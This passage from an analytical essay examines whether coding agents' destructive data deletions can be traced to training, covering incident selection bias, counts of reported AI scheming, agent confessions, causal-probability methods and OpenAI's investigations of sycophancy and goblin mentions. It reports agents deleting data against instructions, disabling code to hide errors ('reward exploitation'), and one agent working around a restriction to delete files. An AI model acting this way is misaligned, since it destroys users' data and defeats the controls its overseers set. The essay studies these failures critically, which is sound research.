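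Questions put to the agent about an incident should be neutral. "List the commands that affected the database, and say what you knew about each target" is less likely to prompt an admission of fault than "Why did you destroy my data?" If the agent mentions carelessness only in reply to the second question, the accusation probably helped produce the admission.

An investigator could test an agent's tendency to confess by taking a harmless session, telling the agent that it had carelessly deleted a folder, and counting how often it agrees. If the agent readily agrees, its confession to a real deletion provides little information. Introspection researchers use a similar control when they measure how often a model reports an injected thought when none was injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) credits a model with awareness only if its detection rate exceeds its false positive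 rate.

Another check is to give the log to a different model and ask it to explain the incident. If the two explanations are much the same, the original agent could also have inferred its explanation from the log, without any special access to its own reasons. That explanation may still be correct, but it should carry the same weight as an outside reader's analysis. The original agent's explanation is more informative if it includes a detail that the other model could not have inferred and that a hidden reasoning trace later confirms.

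The most demanding way to check an agent's explanation is to replay the incident after changing the condition the agent blamed. The PocketOS agent said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. An investigator could rebuild the situation with disposable data and, before the decisive command, tell the agent clearly that production used the same volume. If most copies of the agent stop and ask, the missing information probably mattered. If they go ahead, the agent's explanation was wrong or left out an important cause. Li and colleagues use the same logic on a smaller scale. They remove part of a prompt to see whether the answer changes, and train a model to predict the result.

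Replaying the incident with a different prompt can't confirm an agent's claim that training made it careless, because changing the prompt does not remove a habit from the weights.

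## Which incidents become public

Each deletion discussed so far became public because somebody noticed the loss, told others about it and had a story that people wanted to repeat. Some kinds of failure are more likely than others to meet these conditions, so the reported deletions are not a random sample of what agents do. A pattern that is common in public reports may be rare in actual use, or vice versa.

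### From a lost file to a database entry

People can only report failures they notice. An empty home directory is hard to miss, but other damage can stay hidden for months. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. If an agent deletes a folder that nobody opens again, the loss may never be reported.

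People who notice a loss may post about it to warn others, get help or put pressure on the vendor. But they may keep quiet if their employer forbids them to discuss it, the log contains passwords, or the story would make them look careless, as it did the developer who lost 48,000 files. A user whose agent lists a folder, finds something valuable in it and stops to ask has no loss to report.

Readers then pass on the posts that surprise or alarm them, and journalists choose among the stories that have already spread. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) points out that AI incident databases rely heavily on news reports. The databases therefore favour events that are novel, emotive or obviously harmful. New entries can also take days, weeks or months to appear.

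The databases are small compared with the number of failures that users report elsewhere. The AI Incident Database added incidents 1153 to 1253 from August to October 2025, according to a roundup by Atherton (2025). Those 101 entries cover every kind of AI harm, including deepfake scams and disinformation campaigns, and some of the events happened before August.

An entry in an incident monitor doesn't always correspond to one event. The OECD monitor that produced the doubtful summary of the Kiro outage also has an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Its summary was written by AI, and it covers more than 300 reported incidents from a single month. Counting entries would give all of those incidents together the same weight as an entry about one deleted folder.

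### A million invented sessions

Users' decisions about what to post can make destructive actions look more common than small missteps, even when they are much rarer. Suppose agents make 10,000 small missteps, such as editing a file they should have left alone, and take 100 destructive actions. If users post about one small misstep in 10,000 and one destructive action in 10, the public sees one post about a misstep and ten about destructive actions.

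Destructive actions make up 100 of the 10,100 failures (about 1%) but 10 of the 11 posts (91%), because users are 1,000 times as likely to post about a destructive action as about a small misstep. This difference turns odds of 1 to 100 among the failures into odds of 10 to 1 among the posts. The posts will therefore give a wrong impression of how common destructive actions are among failures, even if every post is accurate.

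A reader who counts these posts will overestimate the share of failures that destroy data, but will underestimate the number of such failures because 90 of the 100 destructive actions never become public.

The posts also don't show how many sessions there were. The same ten posts could have come from ten million sessions instead of one million, which would make the rate of destruction a tenth as high. They could also have come from only ten destructive actions, if every victim had posted.

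Comparing products by the number of complaints about them is risky. If two agents are equally careful but one has five times as many users, it will attract about five times as many complaints. In Al Hasan and Biswas's collection of failures, a few tools such as Claude Code account for many of the cases, and they attribute this concentration to those tools' popularity and busy issue trackers.

To measure a habit that supposedly came from training, an investigator needs to know how often an agent could have deleted something carelessly but checked first. People are least likely to post about those sessions.

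### Why broken instructions and confessions appear together

In both the Replit and PocketOS stories, the agent broke an instruction and then confessed dramatically. These two features can often appear together in famous cases even if they are unrelated. A reader who keeps seeing them together may still conclude that agents knowingly defy their users and admit it when caught.

Another invented set contains 2,500 deletions. The agent broke an explicit instruction in a fifth of the cases, and it later wrote a dramatic confession in a fifth of the cases. The two features are unrelated, so 100 cases have both. Suppose that each feature makes a story five times as likely to go viral.

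| Features of the story | All deletions | Chance of going viral | Viral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,600 | 1% | 16 |
| Broken instruction only | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Confession only | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Both | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| Total | 2,500 | | 81 |

In this example, stories with both a broken instruction and a confession make up 4% of all deletions but 31% of the viral ones, where they are the largest group. The two features are unrelated among viral stories, because 56% of those with a broken instruction include a confession, and so do 56% of those without a broken instruction. A careful reader could discover this, but only by looking up the less memorable stories too.

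In real cases, an agent's confession may be connected to its having ignored an instruction, but the user could be the reason. Users whose instructions an agent ignored are more likely to ask accusingly why it did so, and an accusing question invites a confession. The connection would then not show why the agent disobeyed.

### Two very different measures of severity

Two studies of coding agents give a rough idea of how strong these effects are in practice. Al Hasan and Biswas began with 16,586 issues from the public GitHub pages of 13 models and coding tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety problems, leaving 789, and human annotators confirmed 547 of those as genuine failures. The annotators rated 326 of the failures, or 60%, as high or critical on a five-point severity scale. Among the 547 failures, 134 involved destructive operations and 170 led to data loss.

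Tang and colleagues studied logged sessions and found far less serious damage. Of their 16,118 episodes, 8.44% involved damage easy to reverse, and only 11, or 0.07%, involved damage hard to reverse. In one of the 11, the agent finalized a software release without confirmation, and in another it downgraded core packages, so not all of them were deletions.

The two scales measure different things. A "high" rating on the GitHub scale covers failures that people could repair with a lot of manual work, and "critical" includes the $2,400 cloud bill. The session study's scale measures whether the damage to a system was hard to reverse, so a day spent redoing an agent's work could count only as lost effort.

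The denominators differ even more, and neither is the total number of sessions. The GitHub percentages are shares of problems that someone reported publicly as bugs and that annotators then confirmed as safety failures. The session percentages are shares of the moments when a developer visibly corrected the agent, including complaints that it had asked for confirmation too often.

The closest comparison is between the 150 critical GitHub cases, which are 27% of the total, and the 0.07% in the session study, a ratio of about 400. Differences in definition must explain some of this gap, but probably not all. Even if the session study missed nine in ten cases of lasting damage, the true share would be only about 0.7%. The gap is good evidence that people file bug reports about the worst failures much more readily than about ordinary ones.

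The figure of 11 is itself uncertain. GPT-5.4 labelled the episodes, and in a check of 100 of them it agreed with the researchers' final judgement of severity only 64% of the time. A sample that small could easily contain no cases of lasting damage. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with another model, lasting damage stayed below 2% of episodes. This supports the conclusion that lasting damage is rare, but a limit of 2% is almost 30 times 0.07%.

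Their method also misses some of the cases that matter most. If an agent wipes a database and reports that all is well, and the session ends before the developer objects, the method counts that session as free of failures. A company that had just lost its customers' data might also not publish the chat.

### How bug reports turn into causes

Al Hasan and Biswas also assigned contributing factors to the 547 failures, and some of the labels sound like evidence about training. They attributed 122 failures, or 22%, to "Reward Exploitation", in which an agent pursues a stand-in for success, such as making an error message disappear, without fixing the problem. The label resembles the name of a reinforcement learning fault in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task.

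However, the annotators worked from what users had written and had no information about the rewards that any model received in training. In Al Hasan and Biswas's example of the label, an agent was supposed to fix mismatched data types but instead disabled the code that caused the errors. The disabled code would be visible in the project, but the evidence of the agent's motive is its own later statement that it had been "taking shortcuts", which has all the weaknesses of the confessions discussed earlier.

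The largest factor is "Instruction Prioritization Failure", with 244 failures. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute it partly to the model's attention mechanism, which weighs different pieces of the prompt. They think this mechanism drops prohibitions such as "do not modify the database". They may be right in some cases, but a bug report can't show what the attention mechanism did, or whether compaction had already removed the prohibition from the prompt.

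In two validation sets of 30 and 39 issues, the annotators' agreement with the lead researcher was nearly perfect after correcting for chance. Trained readers therefore classify the same account in the same way, but the account may still leave out the cause.

The selection of cases also favoured faults in models. The researchers started with 19 systems but dropped six agent frameworks because their issue pages mostly concerned tools and usage rather than failures of the underlying models. They later removed setup errors and ordinary bugs. These exclusions make sense for a catalogue of unsafe agent behaviour, but they mean we can't use it to compare how often the harness and the model are at fault.

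Al Hasan and Biswas tried to separate failures caused by the model from those caused by the software around it. In a sample of 15, they attributed nine to the model and six to the software. Even if every judgement was correct, the sample is so small that the model's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Some of the judgements are also debatable. For example, they counted unauthorized operations as software faults, presumably because the software should have blocked them, but the model may have initiated them. They call the result preliminary, and note that public issues rarely include a record of what the agent did internally and often omit the model version.

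The researchers are less cautious in their claims about risk. They write that the danger of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy". Their evidence is that more than 65% of the failures occurred while agents were fixing bugs or configuring systems, and that those failures tended to be severe. But developers may mostly use agents for those tasks. In their discussion of limitations, the researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how likely any kind of task is to fail.

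### Counting incidents on X

The most widely reported count of agent misbehaviour comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organization in London. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X, formerly Twitter, for evidence of scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour that met only half of this definition, so a deletion against a user's wishes could qualify even if the agent hid nothing.

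One study collected 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, include an image or a link to a shared chat, and contain either a term related to scheming or a reaction such as shock, surprise or fear. The search was therefore more likely to find an angry post with a screenshot than a calm technical post-mortem.

A cheap language model reduced the collection to 183,420 posts. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, then scored the strength of each post's evidence from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

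To guard against false reports, the researchers told the scoring model to reject jokes and promotional material, choose the lower of two scores when unsure, and treat doubtful cases as mundane errors. They also excluded experiments and individually reviewed 14 viral incidents to avoid counting them twice. On 52 test posts, Claude's scores matched the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts' scores matched each other.

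Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. A threshold of 6 would have left 182. The researchers acknowledge that some incidents may be based on doctored screenshots or exaggerated claims.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Growing discussion of misbehaving AI therefore can't fully explain the increase in incidents.

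But neither comparison accounts for how much people were using agents. In the invented example, five times as many sessions would produce five times as many posts even if the agents behaved as before. Several new agents and models came out during those five months, including Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-source agent framework OpenClaw. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible causes, but they can't separate these causes using posts alone.

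By contrast, the session study by Tang and colleagues measured a rate, and found that visible breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of this fall may be due to a shift towards command-line agents, which had fewer breakdowns per message than agents built into code editors. The number of incidents can still rise while the rate falls if use grows fast enough. Serious failures can also increase without reversing the fall, because they are too few to affect the overall rate.

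Retellings have tended not to distinguish posts about misbehaviour from the misbehaviour itself. Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says* quotes the Guardian as reporting "a five-fold rise in misbehavior", but the researchers had found a fivefold rise in the number of incidents they could find on one website.

Counts of incidents can also leave out important details of individual cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues illustrate the destruction of data with what is evidently Grigorev's case, which they call a "single misaligned action". They don't mention that he had let the command go ahead. They do concede that limited ability may explain the database deletions better than scheming does.

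A few of the reported cases are more informative about an agent's inclination. In one, an agent reportedly recognized that a restriction prevented it from deleting some files, then found another way to delete them. This suggests a willingness to work around controls, but the evidence is a single post, and nobody knows how many agents met a similar restriction and stopped.

### The later counts

The centre now continues the project as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. It still relies on users' posts on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reported that the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July.

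The near-doubling in July brought the rate to 9.9 incidents a day (306 in total), about the same as the 10.0 a day recorded between 9 February and 12 March (319 in total). If the observatory was still counting in the same way, reports fell by about half between late winter and June and then recovered. A steady growth in carelessness would not produce that pattern, but changes in what people were using or posting about could.

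Another article from the same outlet, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), still presents the July figures as a record. The claim may be based on a different period. An automatically generated news item, DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), gives a record average of 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days to 7 August. That is about 13% above the level of February and March, a much smaller increase than a comparison with June suggests.

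### What companies see and readers do not

So far, the selection of which incidents become public has mostly made agents look more destructive than they are, but it can also hide failures, especially inside companies. The public learned of Kiro's part in the AWS outage and of the lost Swedish television season because insiders spoke to newspapers. Without them, both cases might be missing from every collection of incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think it almost certain that the true rate of the behaviour they track is higher than their data suggests, partly because professional developers often can't share transcripts.

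Public reports may be a very small part of what AI developers know about. *AI*, a newsletter post from September (Parekh, 2026), cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by models. Axios called the problem "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". The figure covers unexpected behaviour in general, not just deletions, and calculating a rate would require the total number of sessions.

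A firm with good backups and restricted credentials may also recover from an agent's mistake before anyone outside hears of it. If so, the public cases will come disproportionately from people with weak safeguards, as the GPT-5.6 deletions did.

Readers need a base rate, such as the number of destructive actions per million sessions. The closest available figure comes from the session study, which found 11 episodes of lasting damage in 20,574 sessions, or about one per 1,900. For the reasons already given, that rate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction, and it covers more than deletions. It also combines many models, so it can't show whether one training method produced a more careless agent than another.

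Developers are better placed to calculate such a rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that companies' internal monitoring could supply base rates for particular behaviours, and the observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. Anthropic's figure for how often users accept permission prompts covers ordinary use as well as failures, as such a rate must, but it doesn't measure harm.

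A useful figure would be the number of deletions by each model version per session in which the agent could have deleted something. Command records could supply part of this, but most deletions are harmless, since agents constantly remove temporary files and old builds. To identify the harmful ones, a developer would also need evidence that the user wanted to keep the data, such as a complaint, an attempt to undo the command or a restored backup.

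## How far one report can shift the odds between explanations

A reader who doesn't know how often agents delete data can still use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how far one report should change their view of why a particular deletion happened. If the rates of deletion with and without the suspected training were known, the reader could also calculate the chance that the deletion would not have happened without that training.

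### What one detail is worth

In its odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose a reader initially thinks that a habit learned in training contributes to one deletion in five, which is odds of 1 to 4. The alternative covers every explanation in which no such habit contributed, such as an ambiguous instruction, a harness fault, a misleading environment or limited ability. The table uses invented probabilities to show how three different details would change those odds.

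| Detail in the report | Probability if a habit contributed | Probability if none did | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a habit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with full permissions ran a delete command | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| The agent had just read a list of the user's documents in the folder, and deleted it without comment | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| A faulty tool had told the agent that the folder was empty | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 2% |

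The first detail appears in many reports, so it barely changes the reader's original estimate of 20%. Most large losses involve broad permissions and a delete command, whatever led the agent to issue it. Even a shocking number of lost files is also weak evidence, unless bigger losses are more likely under one explanation than another.

The second detail is stronger evidence because a hasty agent might well ignore the list, whereas an ambiguous instruction or a broken harness would seldom produce this sequence. But the 5% is an average over all the rival explanations, and one of them, limited ability, could make the detail as likely as the habit does. Suppose the detail has a 30% chance of appearing under limited ability and a 2% chance under the other rivals. If limited ability accounts for a tenth of the rival cases, the average is about 5%. If it accounts for half of them, the average rises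 to 16%, the likelihood ratio falls below 2, and the reader should put the probability of the habit at 32% instead of 60%.

This problem arises in practice because agents often have the relevant information before they act. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents as offline tests and ran current models on them. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by two of the models, the agent had already read a tool output that showed the hazard. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard in its own text. The transcripts are consistent both with haste and with a failure to understand the output.

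Readers can multiply the ratios for several details only if each detail is separate evidence. Twenty articles that repeat Crane's post about PocketOS count as one piece of evidence. A dramatic confession adds little evidence beyond the broken instruction itself if the user prompted it by angrily asking about that instruction. Some failures are also more likely than others to become public, so the probabilities should describe how often such a report would reach a reader, not just how often such an event occurs.

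### From two rates to a probability of causation

Let r₁ be the rate of destructive actions with the suspected training and r₀ the rate without it. If r₁ is 3 per 100,000 sessions and r₀ is 1, the excess fraction is:

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (3 − 1) / 3 = 2/3

On average, one of every three deletions would have happened without the training, so the chance that a randomly chosen deletion would not have is two thirds. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) calls this chance the probability of necessity and shows that the excess fraction equals it only under two assumptions.

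One assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning that sessions with and without the training are alike in everything else that affects deletion. Suppose instead that users give the newer model riskier work, and that those sessions would have had 2 deletions per 100,000 even without the habit. The observed rates would still be 3 and 1 per 100,000, but the training would account for one in three of the newer model's deletions instead of two in three.

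The other assumption is that the training never prevents a deletion that would otherwise have happened. This is doubtful for coding agents, because the training that might make them hasty also teaches them how their tools work. If the training prevents some deletions, and there is still no confounding, the excess fraction is only a lower bound. For example, suppose that half of all sessions are clean-up tasks, and that the training raises their deletion rate from 0 to 5 per 100,000 but lowers the rate in all other sessions from 2 to 1. The overall rates are again 1 without the training and 3 with it, so the excess fraction is two thirds. But five sixths of the deletions with the training happen in clean-up tasks, and all of those are due to the training, so the true share is at least five sixths. With events this rare, the upper bound is 100%, so the overall rates alone show only that the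 probability that the training caused a given deletion is between two thirds and 1.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk before they hold someone responsible. Above that threshold, the excess fraction exceeds one half, so the exposure is more likely than not to have been necessary for the harm if there is no confounding. The test is conservative because, as *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) points out, the probability that the exposure was necessary can exceed 50% even when it less than doubles the risk, if it also prevents some harm.

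Tian and Pearl also invent a lawsuit to show that an average can be badly misleading about a particular case. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 without it, an excess fraction of 12.5%. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users die and 28 of every 1,000 non-users. Among 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users, the trial implies that 28 people would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users already account for all 28, so none of the users would have died without the drug, and it caused both deaths among them. Similarly, a laboratory test on average tasks could give the wrong answer for users who chose to run an agent with full access.

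A habit can also contribute to a loss that would have happened anyway. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine 24 cases of leukemia over 20 years among military personnel exposed to radiation, when 18 would have been expected without it. The radiation may have caused six cases and had nothing to do with the rest, or it may have contributed to all 24 by bringing each forward by five years. The excess fraction is 25% either way, and we can't tell which happened from the case counts for exposed and unexposed people without further biological assumptions. Similarly, a hasty agent might delete a folder at step 10 that a careful one would have deleted at step 40, after looking inside and misunderstanding what it found.

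If the two rates were known, they could replace the guessed starting odds in Bayes' rule. A probability of two thirds is odds of 2 to 1. If the report then showed that a faulty tool had listed the folder as empty, the ratio of 0.1 from the table would reduce those odds to 1 to 5, a probability of 17%.

### Why incident reports supply neither rate

To calculate r₁, an investigator needs the number of destructive actions by models with the suspected training and the number of sessions in which those models ran. Incident reports cover an unknown fraction of the actions and don't give the number of sessions. To calculate r₀, the investigator needs the same two numbers for a comparable model without the training, and such a model may never have existed.

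*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts most AI incidents with collisions of self-driving cars in California. Companies testing these cars on public roads there must report collisions, and the state has records of the miles driven, so investigators can calculate collisions per mile. Deletions by coding agents have no comparable public register.

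Developers do have some figures with denominators. According to Vaughan, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gave a rate of destructive behaviour in internal simulation of 0.019% (19 per 100,000) for its Sol version, against 0.003% (3 per 100,000) for GPT-5.5. The excess fraction is 84%. This large difference counts against the idea that the public simply started noticing deletions. But the two models may differ in size, in the text they learned from and in much of their later training, so the 84% can't be assigned to a habit of carelessness. Simulated work may also differ from what users ask for.

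A single rate is even less useful. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 engaged in one kind of misbehaviour, aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure puts an upper limit on how common the behaviour was, but doesn't show how common it would have been after different training.

### Causes that need each other

In the PocketOS case, the data would have survived if the agent had stopped to ask before deleting the volume, or if the credential it used had covered only staging. The agent's decision and the credential's access were each necessary for the loss, so the probability of causation is 100% for both.

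Shares of causation therefore don't have to add up to 100%. If all three deletions in the earlier example also needed an over-broad credential, narrower credentials would have prevented all three. Different training would have prevented two, so the share is 100% for permissions and 67% for training. Training may still account for some losses even when an investigator finds that permissions account for all of them.

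Wang and colleagues tested for joint causes by changing one thing at a time. They cut off 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, first with the context unchanged and then with a single edit, such as adding a warning to the last tool output or removing time pressure from the task. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. By this test, 118 sessions had at least one cause, and 62 had several.

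Their main experiment also provides a measured pair of rates, though for a hazard in the agent's surroundings, not for training. Each rebuilt incident had controls without the hazard (such as a test suite that shares the live database) that the report blamed. GPT-5.6-luna, one of the OpenAI models they tested, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 549 control sessions. The excess fraction is 99%, so the hazard was necessary for nearly all of the harm. But the model had the same weights in both conditions, so the comparison could not reveal a trained habit.

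They also found that differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. All five are recent models, and any habit they share would add nothing to the differences between them, so the 2% figure doesn't show that training hardly matters. The result does suggest that knowing the situation tells a reader much more than knowing which of the five models was involved.

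### Training compared with what?

The excess fraction depends on what would replace the training, so different values could be correct for different alternatives. Suppose again that r₁ is 3 per 100,000. If the alternative is no reinforcement learning at all, the model may be too poor an agent to delete anything. In that case r₀ is near 0 and the excess fraction is close to 100%, but this is mostly because the later training made the model capable of acting. If the alternative is the same training with a penalty for deleting files outside the task, r₀ might be 1 per 100,000 and the fraction two thirds. If it is the same training with somewhat fewer tasks, r₀ might be 2.7 per 100,000 and the fraction 10%.

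The version with a penalty is closest to what people usually mean when they blame training for carelessness. They think the developer could have trained a more careful agent without giving up too much, not that it should never have trained one.

OpenAI rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving a simulated user's edits in place, and this reward is specific enough to serve as such an alternative. OpenAI added it after finding that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a task. An investigator could define r₁ as the rate after the same training without the simulated user, and r₀ as the rate with it. Comparing the released products would not isolate the effect of the training, because OpenAI also added instructions about this to the Codex harness.

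### How drug safety grades single cases

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, since the illness might have occurred anyway. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) introduced a ten-question questionnaire for grading such cases. A reaction that began after the patient took the drug earns 2 points, improvement on withdrawal earns 1, and recurrence on re-exposure earns 2. Ruling out other causes adds 2 points, while a plausible alternative subtracts 1. A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and 0 or less as "doubtful".

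The questionnaire made judgements much more consistent. When six doctors and pharmacists classified 63 published cases using only the conventional definitions, pairs of them agreed 41% to 57% of the time. With the questionnaire, they agreed 83% to 92% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreement was about alternative causes, which are also the hardest part of explaining a deletion. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that raters could agree and all be wrong, because there was no definite standard to check them against. Raters have agreed less often about liver injury from drugs. LiverTox, a US government reference on the subject, cites a study of 225 suspected cases in which two reviewers using the questionnaire agreed only 45% of the time.

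A typical report of a deletion would score low. If we treat the training as the drug, the report gets 2 points for timing and 1 for objective evidence that the data is gone, then loses 1 because other causes are plausible. With the remaining answers unknown or negative, the total is 2, or "possible". The timing points overstate the case for training, since training always comes before the deletion, whatever the cause. Without them, the score is 0, or "doubtful".

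Missing information is a problem in medicine too. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that four of the scale's ten questions were each answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time. The scale at least records which information is missing, and a similar form for data deletions could record when a log or model version is missing.

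Re-exposure is easier with agents than with patients. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a case report that scored 7, describes a patient whose depression returned when the dose went up again. The report treats the recurrence as supportive, not confirmatory, because about a quarter of the earlier exposure was probably still in the patient's body. An investigator with the right records can start an agent from the same saved state many times, with nothing left over from the previous run.

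However, the investigator can't withdraw the training the way a doctor withdraws a drug, because the agent's weights are the product of that training. Switching to another model changes far more than the suspected habit. Running the same model again leaves any habit in place, so a repeated deletion doesn't show that training caused the deletions.

The scale also handles joint causes poorly. The review *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* notes that the scale assesses one drug at a time and does not consider interactions. When a patient has taken several drugs, LiverTox advises treating the highest-scoring one as the cause, though it adds that doctors should consider interactions. Applied to PocketOS, that approach would pick either the agent or the credential, when the loss needed both. The instructions do make one distinction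 that is useful here. A factor that only makes a patient more susceptible does not count as an alternative cause, and an over-broad credential is closer to a susceptibility than to a rival explanation of why the agent chose to delete.

### What a single report can prove

Some single cases in medicine can show a drug's role without a score. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, give the example of a kidney stone made entirely or mostly of a drug. The stone's composition shows, without a comparison group, that the drug was at least a major contributor. They add that measuring the size of the risk still requires other studies.

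Wisp's log and the database's records come close to meeting this standard for the immediate cause of the data loss. They link the loss to the command, but not to anything in the model's training. Comparable evidence about training would have to include something that only the training could have supplied, such as an agent trying to clean up a folder whose unusual name existed only in the developer's private practice environments. None of the reports discussed so far contains anything like that.

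A well-documented report can also prove that something is possible. One verified case of an agent deleting a database and its backups with a single request refutes a claim that the product's safeguards make this impossible, even if such deletions are rare.

Reports can also expose reproducible faults. In one incident that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the agent copied placeholders for photos stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage, instead of the photos themselves, and then deleted the originals. Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 each repeated the mistake in three out of three attempts, and neither lost files in the controls. A later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not make the mistake when the researchers ran it in their own harness. Sonnet 4.6 had failed there under the same conditions, so something about the newer model probably made the difference. It could be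 a more careful habit or better knowledge of how iCloud works.

A report may be true even if the incident can't be reproduced. In 12 of their 108 tests, including cloud versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions, Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the incident with any model. They attribute most of these failures to reports that describe the harmful command but little of the session before it.

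Finally, a report can suggest a hypothesis worth testing. In several of the deletions described earlier, a careful method failed and the agent tried a blunter one. This pattern may be less common than those cases suggest, since only 2 of 199 eligible incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue have "failure escalation" as their root cause. But the catalogue gives each incident just one root cause, and it lists Grigorev's, which is one of those cases, under "wrong target". To find out how common the pattern is, someone would have to look for it in the sessions themselves.

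## What developers have found when they looked for causes in training

Developers can examine what incident reports leave out: the exact weights, large numbers of session logs, and the history of training, including which outputs earned reward. OpenAI has published several investigations that use these records. In the most convincing one, it traced a habit of mentioning goblins to a particular reward. Its published evidence about destructive actions is much less complete.

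### Flattery and goblins

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. Three days later, it gave a more complicated account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

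OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one updated model. This update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

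An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.8, while each of two new signals scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If only one new signal is added, with a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.90 to 0.82, so a developer who tested each new signal separately would see no problem. If both are added and each get a fifth, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.80.

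The main comparison was between the model before and after the update. The earlier version, which OpenAI restored, gave more balanced responses, so the update as a whole is very likely a cause of the flattery. The evidence that any particular change contributed is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not report retraining the model with one change left out at a time. It also found that the memory feature made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

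OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a more specific account of how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The investigators first looked at where the words appeared. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so responses with it averaged about 78 times as many mentions as responses without it.

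The prompt alone might have explained this, so OpenAI turned to the training records. It compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, and thinks the habit had carried over into later training through the models' own rewarded outputs.

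This is close to the evidence needed to show that training caused deletions: a reward that favoured the behaviour, an increase during training, and a spread to situations where the reward never applied. But OpenAI did not report training an otherwise identical model without the reward, so another part of the training could have raised mentions both with and without the prompt. The later fall in GPT-5.4's goblin mentions doesn't rule this out, because it followed the retirement of the personality and its prompt.

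Mentions of goblins are also much easier to study than careless deletions. A text search finds every mention, but a search for delete commands would mostly find harmless ones.

### Training against destructive actions

OpenAI has tried to train its coding models not to undo the user's edits, which is one kind of destructive action. It rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving a simulated user's edits in place. It had already used the same method on GPT-5.2-Codex, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

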